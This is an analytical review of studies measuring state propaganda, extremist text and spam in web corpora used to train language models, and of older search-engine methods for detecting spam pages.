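The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model could recite it because Common Crawl had captured it 17 times. Common Crawl released five snapshots in 2023 and rarely fetches an address twice for the same snapshot, so the captures probably came from at least four addresses. These could be variants of RT's own address, mirrors or scraped reposts. DFRLab does not distinguish between them, although the difference matters for judging the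 effect of copying. The model may also have learned the article from copies outside Common Crawl.

Reliable Recent News, which DFRLab calls "Reliable Russian News", was part of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. DFRLab concludes from the failed test that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model trains on it. Meta may have filtered the site out. But the 10,000 pages may instead have carried thousands of different articles, each captured only a few times. The model could then have trained on all of them, but on too few copies of any one article to reproduce its text.

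Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of websites run by Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Articles on these sites appear only after a browser runs JavaScript, a programming language for web pages, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. DFRLab checked several of the pages Common Crawl had stored and found no article text. This accidental protection would not apply to the same articles on a website that displays text without JavaScript.

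Glassbridge sites also host paid press releases, which don't depend on JavaScript. One, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq War around the time of the American president's March 2023 Summit for Democracy. The model reproduced it almost word for word, including the documentary's title. Companies write press releases for others to republish, and this one also ran on the distribution service PR Newswire, so the model may have learned the text from a copy outside Glassbridge.

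DFRLab acknowledges that Meta filters and deduplicates its data, that the model is about two generations old, and that nobody can reconstruct a training set from such tests. It reports only a handful of successful examples. It did not test ordinary news articles with similar numbers of captures, so the audit can't show whether models memorize propaganda more readily than other text. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes beyond what it tested.

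### State media in FineWeb

Archived pages still have to pass a corpus builder's filters. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for state media in finished training corpora. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. They used a language model to suggest web addresses for the outlets and checked these by hand, which gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets.

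They then extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. The English data ran from 2013 to mid-2025 and the rest to mid-2024. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They named the dataset WorldStateMedia.

The dataset contains only pages from the outlets' own websites. It includes an RT article on rt.com but not a copy of that article on Infowars. It therefore measures how much state media reaches a corpus directly, but not how much republishing networks add.

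Li and colleagues divided the outlets into controlled ones, such as RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC. The controlled group includes broadcasters from Singapore and Qatar, and since 2025 Voice of America, so its members are not necessarily fringe. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole became a smaller part of the corpus. The last two rows of this table show each group's share of all English pages, calculated by multiplying the study's figures.

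| Share | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media among all English pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets among state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets among all English pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets among all English pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus grew only slightly, while independent outlets almost disappeared from it. The change came in two steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the 2024 change to publishers that opted out of crawling.

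The analysis uses the 2025 ratings for every year, although some outlets had different ratings earlier. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is 11 points lower than with the 2025 ratings.

The share on particular subjects can also be larger than the overall 0.19%. Li and colleagues compared English articles from outlets controlled by Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the factual statements that the researchers extracted. The comparison excludes private and foreign news, so it doesn't measure Russia's share of all the text about Crimea in the corpus.

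State media has a much larger share in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

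For Uyghur and Belarusian, the ratings do not cover all outlets, so the controlled share could be higher. A high share can also come from independent public broadcasters, as it does for Norwegian and Māori. Languages with little other text on the web are especially exposed to whichever large publisher uses them.

The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that CSMaP reported for CulturaX. CSMaP's researchers matched the text of articles wherever it appeared, while Li and colleagues matched website addresses. Copies on other sites could explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different corpora and lists of sources. Nobody has applied both methods to the same corpus.

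### Repeated captures of the same articles

FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so WorldStateMedia can contain the same page many times. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest capture of each URL, the dataset shrank from 118 million articles to 58 million. Nearly all of the loss was in English, which fell from 79 million articles to 21 million, while the other languages together fell from 39 million to 37 million.

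English addresses therefore appeared almost four times each, on average, in the filtered corpus. Of 3,000 examined articles that shared an address with another, 59% were identical, and the rest differed slightly in their headers, footers or layout.

The researchers compared addresses, not text, so the same article at two addresses would still count twice. The drop to 58 million therefore doesn't measure scraped reposts. In the formula for exposure count, it concerns the number of captures of each page and leaves the number of copies unknown.

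### The retrieval experiment

Li and colleagues also tested how models answer when given state media articles. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belongs to. They used 720 questions, asked each in the languages of the countries involved, and gave the models relevant articles from the dataset. They counted an English answer as accurate if it agreed with Wikipedia.

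State media articles made the English answers less accurate in 8 of 16 settings and more accurate in 2. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. Wikipedia had an advantage because it also supplied the correct answers, but that doesn't explain why answers were often less accurate with state media articles than with no articles.

The largest differences between languages appeared when a model read only English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language. The researchers measured bias by comparing accuracy in the language of the country that controls a territory with accuracy in the other claimants' languages. For the models Llama and Command-R, the gap exceeded 100%, meaning accuracy was more than twice as high in the controlling country's language. Mixing articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages but less accurate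 in English.

The experiment tested retrieval, so it doesn't show that training on the same articles would have similar effects. The models were also old by late 2026, and the researchers did not test newer ones, leaving that for later work.

### Publishers that block crawlers

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) provides more direct evidence about opting out. It compares the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets with the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

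These figures are for OpenAI's crawler. The researchers found a similar pattern for Common Crawl's crawler when they grouped 15,200 websites by the politics of their audiences. Websites with a politically mixed audience were more likely to block crawlers than websites with a strongly partisan audience. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the two groups blocked Common Crawl at nearly equal rates of 2.6% and 3.0%.

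Over the same period, the share of FineWeb's tokens that came from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in a 2020 snapshot to 0.26% in a 2025 one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report more text from strongly partisan websites, but the relative increase they give ranges from 12% to more than 50% in different parts of their paper. They do not claim that blocking caused the increase. But the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, which is one measure of quality, rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

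Older snapshots still contain what these publishers wrote before they opted out. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, came from pages whose websites now block Common Crawl from them. The loss is therefore greatest for recent events.

A robots.txt file applies only to the site that publishes it. If a newspaper blocks the crawler but a content farm that scrapes its articles does not, Common Crawl can store the repost without the original. No study has measured how often this happens.

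## How much extremist and spam text open corpora contain

An open corpus can hold billions of pages, too many to read, so researchers estimate its harmful content from random samples or search the whole corpus for something a computer can recognise. Published rates range from about 0.05% of documents to more than 16%, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Early audits

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, mostly to find out where its text came from. They found that it skewed towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

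*What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) compared ten corpora and used an automatic classifier to find toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. Toxic language is a poor measure of extremism because a forum insult can count as toxic, while a calmly written extremist essay may not.

They also counted exact copies by giving each document a short fingerprint that identical texts share. In the Pile, whose builders deliberately repeated some sources, 139 million of 211 million documents had at least one exact copy, and in RedPajama about half did. C4 had none because its builders had removed them, but it still contained many pages made from one template and large groups of pages with the same keywords in different orders, probably to attract search traffic.

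The most copied texts were boilerplate. One login notice appeared 1.8 million times in the corpus OSCAR, and one plant-name template appeared 213,900 times in RedPajama. Elazar and colleagues did not break the counts down by subject or politics, so the counts don't show whether extremist articles had more copies than other articles.

### Extremist text in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis searched a sample of 200,000 Dolma documents for extremist text using two automatic checks. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 of the documents that passed both.

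In the first check, four language models classified every document as extremist or not under each of three definitions (the British government's, Berger's and Schmid's). They also classified each document using a combined prompt, under which meeting any of the three definitions was enough. A consistent model should flag more documents with the combined prompt than with any single definition. In the second check, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reviewed the flagged documents using the combined definition.

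The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, followed by the number that GPT-4o mini confirmed.

| Model | British | Berger | Schmid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 587 → 225 | 1,356 → 286 | 1,058 → 241 | 1,262 → 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 519 → 221 | 373 → 189 | 680 → 233 | 986 → 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 315 → 195 | 367 → 208 | 329 → 193 | 526 → 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 → 150 | 301 → 176 | 205 → 157 | 390 → 217 |

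The models' results differed widely. Under Schmid's definition, Llama flagged five times as many documents as Gemma. Llama also failed the consistency test, since it flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than with the combined prompt. Nikolaev and Mattheis judged Llama unreliable and thought Qwen 3.5 had the best balance, while Gemma raised the fewest false alarms but missed more.

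With the combined prompt, the second check narrowed the range of totals from 390–1,262 documents to 217–280. But GPT-4o mini reviewed all four lists, so any bias in its judgement would affect them all. The closer agreement doesn't show that the remaining documents were extremist.

Mattheis read ten of Gemma's confirmed texts for each definition, going through them three times on different days.

| What the text contained | Number of texts |
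|---|---|
| Right-wing extremist narratives | 9, including 2 that called for violence |
| Left-wing extremist narratives | 1 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 6 |
| News about extremist or terrorist events | 4 |
| Other violent or highly partisan text | 4 |
| Local politics that Mattheis could not judge without more context | 4 |
| An attempt to make extreme beliefs seem normal | 1 |
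| Nothing of concern | 1 |

The definitions picked out different material. Of the ten texts found with the British definition, five were extremist and none was purely hate speech. Using Berger's definition, which centres on hostility between groups, turned up two extremist texts and four of hate speech.

Of the 30 texts, 16 contained extremist narratives or hate speech. Gemma and GPT-4o mini had confirmed between 150 and 217 documents, depending on the prompt. If about half of those were also extremist or hateful, the total would be roughly 100, which gives the estimate of 1 in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's five billion documents would include 2.5 million such texts. Nikolaev and Mattheis more cautiously put the number in the hundreds of thousands, which would hold even if they had overcounted tenfold.

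Only 10 of the 30 texts were extremist in the narrower sense. Without the hate speech, the rate would fall to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 4,000.

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they could not recheck the documents that the models had rejected. But the correction for false alarms could be wrong in either direction because it is based on only 30 texts. With a sample that small, the true share of extremist and hateful texts among the confirmed documents could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

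None of the 30 texts was jihadist, although one was a news story about a jihadist attack. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove jihadist text more thoroughly because official lists of banned organisations mostly name jihadist groups. Language may also matter, because Dolma is in English and Islamic State's main site was in Arabic. A sample of 30 is also too small to rule out a modest amount of jihadist text in Dolma. If 5% of the confirmed documents were jihadist, a random draw of 30 would miss all of them about one time in five, and Dolma would contain around 200,000 such documents.

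### Why the sample cannot measure copying

The extremist and hateful texts each came from a different domain. The sources included a white nationalist blog, the official site of a Philippine revolutionary movement, a parody encyclopedia and an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. The archive holds copied text, but investigators published it to expose the groups.

Most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document to the sample, so domain names were a weak guide to harmful pages. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, supplied five. If that rate holds across the corpus, Dolma contains about 125,000 Kiwi Farms pages.

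A text reposted on 1,000 sites would turn up on different domains, so finding 16 different domains is not evidence against copying. Sixteen random web pages would usually come from different domains anyway, because each site supplies only a small share of the pages. In C4, the largest site supplies less than 0.05%.

Repeated texts would be better evidence, but a sample of one document in 25,000 would contain few of them even if copying were common. Suppose that half of Dolma's estimated 2.5 million extremist and hateful documents were copies of just 1,250 texts, with 1,000 copies each. The number of matching pairs in the sample would be about:

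**expected pairs = number of texts × (copies ÷ 25,000)² ÷ 2 = 1,250 × 0.04² ÷ 2 = 1**

The sample would contain about 50 of these documents, but probably only one pair with the same text. Mattheis read only a fraction of the confirmed documents and would probably have missed that pair. In this study, a corpus with this much copying would therefore look almost the same as a corpus with none.

### Harmful pages in three web corpora

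Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a much larger sample and a wider definition of harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, they labelled 3 million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They wanted to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. Keyword searches, which Luccioni and Viviano had used in a 2021 audit of Common Crawl, are bad at this because a medical article on suicide prevention shares many words with a page that encourages suicide.

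For each of five kinds of harm, GPT-4o labelled a page "toxic" if the page promoted the harm, "topical" if the page discussed it neutrally, and "safe" otherwise. Extremist text could fall under two of the five headings. "Hate and violence" includes promoting racial hatred and endorsing terrorism. "Ideological harm" includes political radicalisation, but also health disinformation and pseudoscience, so an anti-vaccine page would count too.

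| Toxic pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Ideological harm appeared in 0.24% of the Common Crawl pages, or about 2,400 of the million. The rate was at least twice as high in C4 and FineWeb, the two filtered corpora. This could have happened without the filters favouring such pages, because Common Crawl contains many pornographic and shopping pages, and removing them raises the share of everything that remains. Mendu and colleagues found that news, health and social topics made up more of both filtered corpora than of Common Crawl. The share of topical pages also rose, from 3.4% in Common Crawl to 10.6% in FineWeb.

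To test GPT-4o's labels, two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand. For ideological harm, 80% of the pages GPT-4o called toxic were toxic (a precision of 0.80), but it found only 57% of the toxic pages (a recall of 0.57). For hate and violence, precision was 0.73 and recall was 0.61.

These scores cannot be used to correct the rates in the table, because the researchers chose the test pages to cover every harm, and about a tenth of them contained toxic ideological text. Harmless pages are far more common in a random sample of the web, so the model has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The number of false alarms among the 3 million pages is unknown.

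Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a small model for filtering whole corpora. They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Type of toxic page | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Ideological harm | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
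| Hate and violence | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

HarmFormer's overall score was 0.85, but its results were weak for the two categories that include extremist text. It missed more than half of the pages labelled as hate and violence, and about 4 in 10 of its flags in that category were wrong. Many of the pages it wrongly flagged reported hateful statements without endorsing them. The test labels came from GPT-4o, so the scores measure how closely HarmFormer matches GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones.

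The rate of 0.2–0.3% for hate and violence is four to six times the estimate for Dolma, but the two studies used different categories and different checks. In the study with the higher rate, nobody read a random sample of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic to count the false alarms. In the Dolma study, the two automatic checks alone would have given 0.11–0.14% with the combined prompt, and expert reading cut that by about half.

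### A content farm network in Slovak FineWeb-2

A single spam operation can take up a large share of a corpus in a smaller language. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), AI agents searching the Slovak part of FineWeb-2 for defects found a content farm network on Firebase, Google's free hosting service. Its addresses combine phrases such as "how to get rich" with random letters. Its pages consist of scraped fragments of financial glossaries, news, and unrelated questions and answers, and some pages switch language partway through.

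Firebase's two domains supplied 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the Slovak corpus. In a check of 19 documents, 74% were defective, which would put the spam closer to 4% of the corpus, though the sample is very small. Even then, the network would make up a far larger share of the Slovak corpus than extremist text appears to make up of Dolma.

The deduplication software found almost no near-duplicates among these documents, probably because each page combines the fragments differently. Counting copies of whole documents would therefore miss most of this copying.

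### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, but many publish their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains traces of the text used to build it, including phrases that appeared unusually often.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes and counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, updates the counts and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Suppose the four-character phrase ABCD appears 1,000 times and its characters rarely occur elsewhere. After merging more frequent pairs, the method can merge A with B and C with D. AB and CD then appear side by side 1,000 times, so the whole phrase can become one token.

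The order of a tokenizer's merges contains information about its training text, because the pair merged at each step must have been at least as frequent as any other pair. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which indicates a large amount of computer code. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses these frequency conditions as inequalities and solves for the mix of languages and sources that fits them best. It estimates that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English.

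Tokenizers usually split text at spaces before merging, so "watch online" could not become a single token however often it appeared. Chinese has no spaces between words, so whole phrases can merge into single tokens. Repeated spam phrases can therefore appear in a tokenizer's vocabulary in Chinese when their English equivalents would not.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, researcher Tianle Cai noticed spam among the model's longest Chinese tokens. More than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites, according to MIT Technology Review findings quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. The longest token advertised free pornographic videos. Experts blamed poor data cleaning, according to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database.

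In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six specialists and six students labelled the vocabulary's Chinese tokens, searching Google for those with unclear meanings. Of about 1,660 tokens longer than two characters, they considered 773 (46.6%) polluted, including 459 gambling phrases and 219 pornographic ones. The rest were mostly about online video, such as "watch online", or had no clear purpose. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives the combined share for gambling and pornography as 23%, but its table contains the same counts, which work out to 41%.

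Other vocabularies contained far fewer polluted tokens. Alibaba's Qwen models had 48, or 1% of their long Chinese tokens, and DeepSeek's had 17, or 0.17%. These counts may be too high, because the researchers' automatic detector flagged ordinary terms such as "sexual disease" and the name of a popular licensed game. GPT-4's older vocabulary had none, which Zhang and colleagues take as a possible sign of cleaner data. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4's vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens that could contain spam phrases. Llama 3's vocabulary, which includes GPT-4's tokens, has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

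### From tokens to a share of pages

To estimate how often a phrase appeared, Zhang and colleagues used its position in the vocabulary. Tokens created early tend to be more common. They trained tokenizers on four open corpora, counted the tokens and fitted the formula:

**estimated frequency = eᵃ × (position in the vocabulary)ᵇ**

The constants a and b come from the fit, and b is negative because frequency falls as the position number rises. The researchers tested the method on the Chinese part of mC4, a multilingual version of C4, and estimated that polluted tokens made up 3.13% of the text. A direct count gave 2.14%, so the estimate was nearly 50% too high but had the right order of magnitude.

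They then applied the method to GPT-4o, using the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Her name is token 185,946 in a vocabulary of about 200,000. From that position, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the text. On pages in Common Crawl that mention her, the name makes up about 0.017% of the text, a figure implied by their result. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of the text that comes from such pages:

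**0.000085% ÷ 0.017% = 0.5%**

As a check, Zhang and colleagues mixed pages about her into the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. Her name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary, while other rates gave clearly different positions. It is unclear what the 0.5% is a share of, because the Pile is mostly English, but they also describe the figure as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training data alone. OpenAI has not published the data that could settle this.

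The researchers' claim that the name appeared 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello" is doubtful. The two tokens have similar positions (185,946 and 188,633), so the formula should give them nearly equal frequencies. Most of the difference probably comes from length, because the researchers' calculation of text share multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

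The vocabulary shows which phrases were repeated, but not whether whole pages were copied. Zhang and colleagues found a news page in mC4 with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times above and below an otherwise normal article. Spammers can make a phrase frequent in this way without copying a whole document.

The text used to train a tokenizer can also differ from the model's training data. GPT-4o succeeded 54% of the time when asked to repeat polluted tokens, compared with 96% for normal Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered the model's training data more strictly than the tokenizer's. Later models can also inherit an old vocabulary. According to OpenAI's document for its open-weight gpt-oss models, their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, although the company filtered their pretraining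 data for harmful content.

### The missing copy counts

No published study appears to compare how many copies of extremist and ordinary texts a training corpus contains. Either kind could have more copies per text, since sympathisers repost extremist essays but hosts also remove them, and aggregators routinely copy ordinary news.

Researchers could measure the difference with existing methods. They would match each of a few hundred confirmed extremist documents from a corpus with an ordinary document of similar length, age and type of site, then search the whole corpus for exact copies and near-duplicates of both groups. The matching is necessary because login notices can have a million copies, which makes the average document a poor comparison.

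For each text, researchers should count documents, URLs and domains separately. Ten captures of one URL and ten reposts on different sites both produce ten documents, but only the reposts are evidence of copying between sites. Researchers would also need to separate reposts from news articles that quote an extremist text to report on it.

Random sampling creates a further difficulty, because a text with 1,000 copies is 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a text with one. To find the average number of copies per distinct text, researchers would have to correct for this. If they sample n documents whose texts have c₁, c₂, … cₙ copies in the corpus, the estimate is:

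**average copies per text = n ÷ (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/cₙ)**

Suppose a sample of 100 documents contains 50 whose text appears once in the corpus and 50 whose text appears 1,000 times. The plain average is about 500 copies, but the corrected average is about 2, because nearly all the distinct texts in the corpus appear only once. Both averages are useful, since the plain one describes how heavily copied a typical document is and the corrected one does the same for a typical distinct text.

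The search should cover the raw crawl as well as the finished corpus, since filters and deduplication can remove most of the copies. For *Olmo 3*, the first filters alone cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Comparing the number of copies before and after filtering would show whether extremist texts lose a larger or smaller share of their copies than ordinary texts do.

A much smaller first attempt could use the 30 texts that Mattheis read, all of which Nikolaev and Mattheis print in an appendix. Anyone with a searchable index of Dolma could count the copies of the 16 that were extremist or hateful.

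## What search engine research found about detecting spam pages

Search companies were fighting spam pages long before anyone trained a large language model on a web crawl. Their researchers developed content methods, which examine the page itself, and link methods, which look at what other sites link to it. Most of the detailed published tests use crawls from 2003 to 2009, so they cover spam from that period.

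### Scoring a page by its content

For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from an August 2004 crawl by Microsoft's MSN Search. They read every page and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam, meaning pages built to raise a search ranking rather than to help a reader. The crawler already avoided some spam, so the share on the open web was probably higher. About 70% of the sampled pages from .biz domains were spam, but none from .edu domains were.

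They then looked for measurable traces of the spammers' tricks.

| Feature | Trick it detects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Repeating text so that a page seems more relevant | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Words in the title | Filling the title with search terms | Most pages with 24 or more title words were spam |
| Average word length | Joining words, as in "freemp3", to catch searches typed without spaces | Half the pages that averaged 8 letters were spam, and all those that averaged 10 |
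| Share of very common words | Picking words at random from a dictionary | Spam was more frequent on pages with few common words |

The compression ratio is a page's original size divided by its size after compression with the program gzip. Gzip replaces repeated passages with short references to their first occurrence, so a page that repeats one paragraph twenty times shrinks far more than ordinary prose. The median page had a ratio of 2.1. This feature detects repetition within a page but not between pages, so an article copied to 300 sites has about the same ratio on each.

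Another feature measures how common a page's phrases are. For a page with k overlapping three-word phrases, the score is:

**score = −(1 ÷ k) × the sum of log P(phrase) over all k phrases**

P(phrase) is the phrase's share of all three-word phrases in the crawl, so a high score means the page consists of rare phrases. Spam was more frequent at both ends of the scale, probably because some spam repeats the same phrases and some consists of random words. A variant measures how likely each word is after the two before it, which is a simple version of what a language model estimates. Language models write by choosing likely words, so their text would probably score like ordinary prose.

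The best single feature, the compression ratio, found only 27.9% of the spam, so Ntoulas and colleagues combined the features in a decision tree. A decision tree classifies a page through a series of tests, such as whether it contains more than a given share of the most popular words. They trained ten trees in turn, giving extra weight to pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and classified each page by the trees' combined vote. This method found 86.2% of the spam, and 91.1% of the pages it flagged were spam. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3%.

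### Spreading trust through links

A spammer controls every word on a spam page but has less control over who links to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used this to spread trust outwards from a few sites that a person had checked. Their method assumes that good sites seldom link to spam. It calculates the trust score t of a site p as:

**t(p) = α × (the sum, over all sites q that link to p, of t(q) ÷ the number of sites q links to) + (1 − α) × d(p)**

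For each checked site, called a seed, d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds, and for every other site it is 0. The constant α is 0.85, so trust weakens with each link. A site that links to many others passes only a little trust to each. The computer applies the formula to every site 20 times.

PageRank uses the same formula but gives every site an equal d(p). A farm of thousands of sites therefore starts with some PageRank because of its size, but it has no TrustRank until a chain of links from a seed reaches it.

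Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method with a web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good, pages 5 to 7 are spam, and pages 2 and 4 are the seeds.

| Page | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Good | Good, seed | Good | Good, seed | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| Trust score | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Page 4 receives 0.15 × 1/2 = 0.075 as a seed. Page 2 links to two pages, so page 4 also receives half of what page 2 passes on, which is 0.85 × 0.18 ÷ 2, or about 0.077. The total is 0.15. Page 4 links only to page 5, so page 5 receives 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.13. This one bad link gives page 5, a spam page, a higher score than page 3, which is good. Page 1 is also good, but it scores 0 because nobody links to it.

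The researchers applied TrustRank to 31 million sites that AltaVista had crawled by August 2003. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so the method could not tell good from bad among them. Spammers also got links from good sites by setting up what the researchers call honey pots, which are pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but contain hidden links to spam.

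Copying also complicated the choice of seeds. The researchers wanted seeds that led to many other sites, but many of the best candidates were spam. Some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and so had pages with a huge number of outgoing links. The researchers kept only candidates listed in a major web directory, which cut the list from 25,000 to about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and chose 178, all run by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company.

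To test TrustRank scores, the researchers sorted sites by PageRank into 20 groups, then by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes. One researcher judged a sample of 748 sites and classed 135 as spam. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam, while almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second PageRank group were spam. Relying on one person's judgement is a weakness because the line between spam and ordinary self-promotion is often unclear.

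### Domain rankings on two larger crawls

Simpler measures did better in a later comparison. In *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018) compared rankings of the domains in two academic crawls, IRLbot (6.3 billion pages, 2007) and ClueWeb09 (1 billion pages, 2009). They wanted a ranking that would help a crawler decide which domains to spend a large share of its time on. They opened the top 1,000 domains under each ranking in a browser and counted the spam.

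| Ranking | What raises a domain's score | Spam in IRLbot's top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Links from domains that themselves score highly | About 40 |
| OPIC | The same, calculated in a single round | About 40 |
| In-degree | The number of domains that link to it | 9 |
| Supporters | The number of domains exactly two links away | 1 |

The ClueWeb09 results were similar, with two spam domains in the top 1,000 by supporters. PageRank and OPIC each ranked a spam domain in IRLbot's top ten, where it could have taken up an enormous share of a crawl.

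Cui and colleagues compared TrustRank with other rankings using Google's public site ratings and a blacklist of domains associated with email spam. TrustRank beat PageRank in most comparisons and roughly tied with in-degree, and counting supporters did better than all three. They wanted a method that needed no manual checking, so they generated TrustRank's list of trusted sites automatically. The version that did best used google.com as its only trusted site. The comparison therefore doesn't show how TrustRank would have done with carefully chosen sites like the original 178.

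In-degree is also vulnerable to republishing networks whose sites link to each other. In both crawls, hundreds of domains related to worldnews.com linked to real news articles and to nearly every other domain in the group. The links within the group pushed its domains high up the in-degree ranking, although Google gave them its lowest rating. Counting supporters kept the group out of the top 10,000 because this measure counts only domains two links away, and the group's members are one link apart. Cui and colleagues estimate that a farm would need millions of domains to compete with reputable sites on this measure.

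Counting domains three links away worked badly. The obscure domain hotsiteskey.info had a link from adobe.com, which put 15.6 million domains exactly three links from it, compared with 6.2 million for google.com. Harmonic centrality, the measure Common Crawl uses, counts domains at all distances. From the study's IRLbot counts, it would give hotsiteskey.info about 64% of google.com's score. The domain could still rank far below google.com if many ordinary domains score in between.

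### Filtering ClueWeb09

ClueWeb09 is a collection of about 1 billion web pages, roughly 500 million of them in English. In 2009, research groups used it for TREC, an annual evaluation in which competing search systems answer the same queries. When systems searched all the English pages, assessors judged on average only 25% of the first ten results relevant, compared with 38% when systems searched a subset of about 50 million pages.

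In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) describe checking their search results for suspected spam. They came from two groups that had entered the TREC evaluation with different search methods. One group checked 756 top-ten results for its own trial queries and judged 81% to be spam. The other checked 461 results for TREC queries and judged 63% to be spam. They counted low-quality junk as spam even if nobody had meant to deceive, because an author's intent is hard to judge. These percentages apply only to top results, which spammers target, and not to the whole collection.

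Their filter was extremely simple. It treated a page, including its HTML code, as a string of characters and noted which four-character sequences occurred in the first 35,000. "Free mp3", for example, contains "Free", "ree ", "ee m", "e mp" and " mp3". Each sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of these weights:

**probability of spam = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))**

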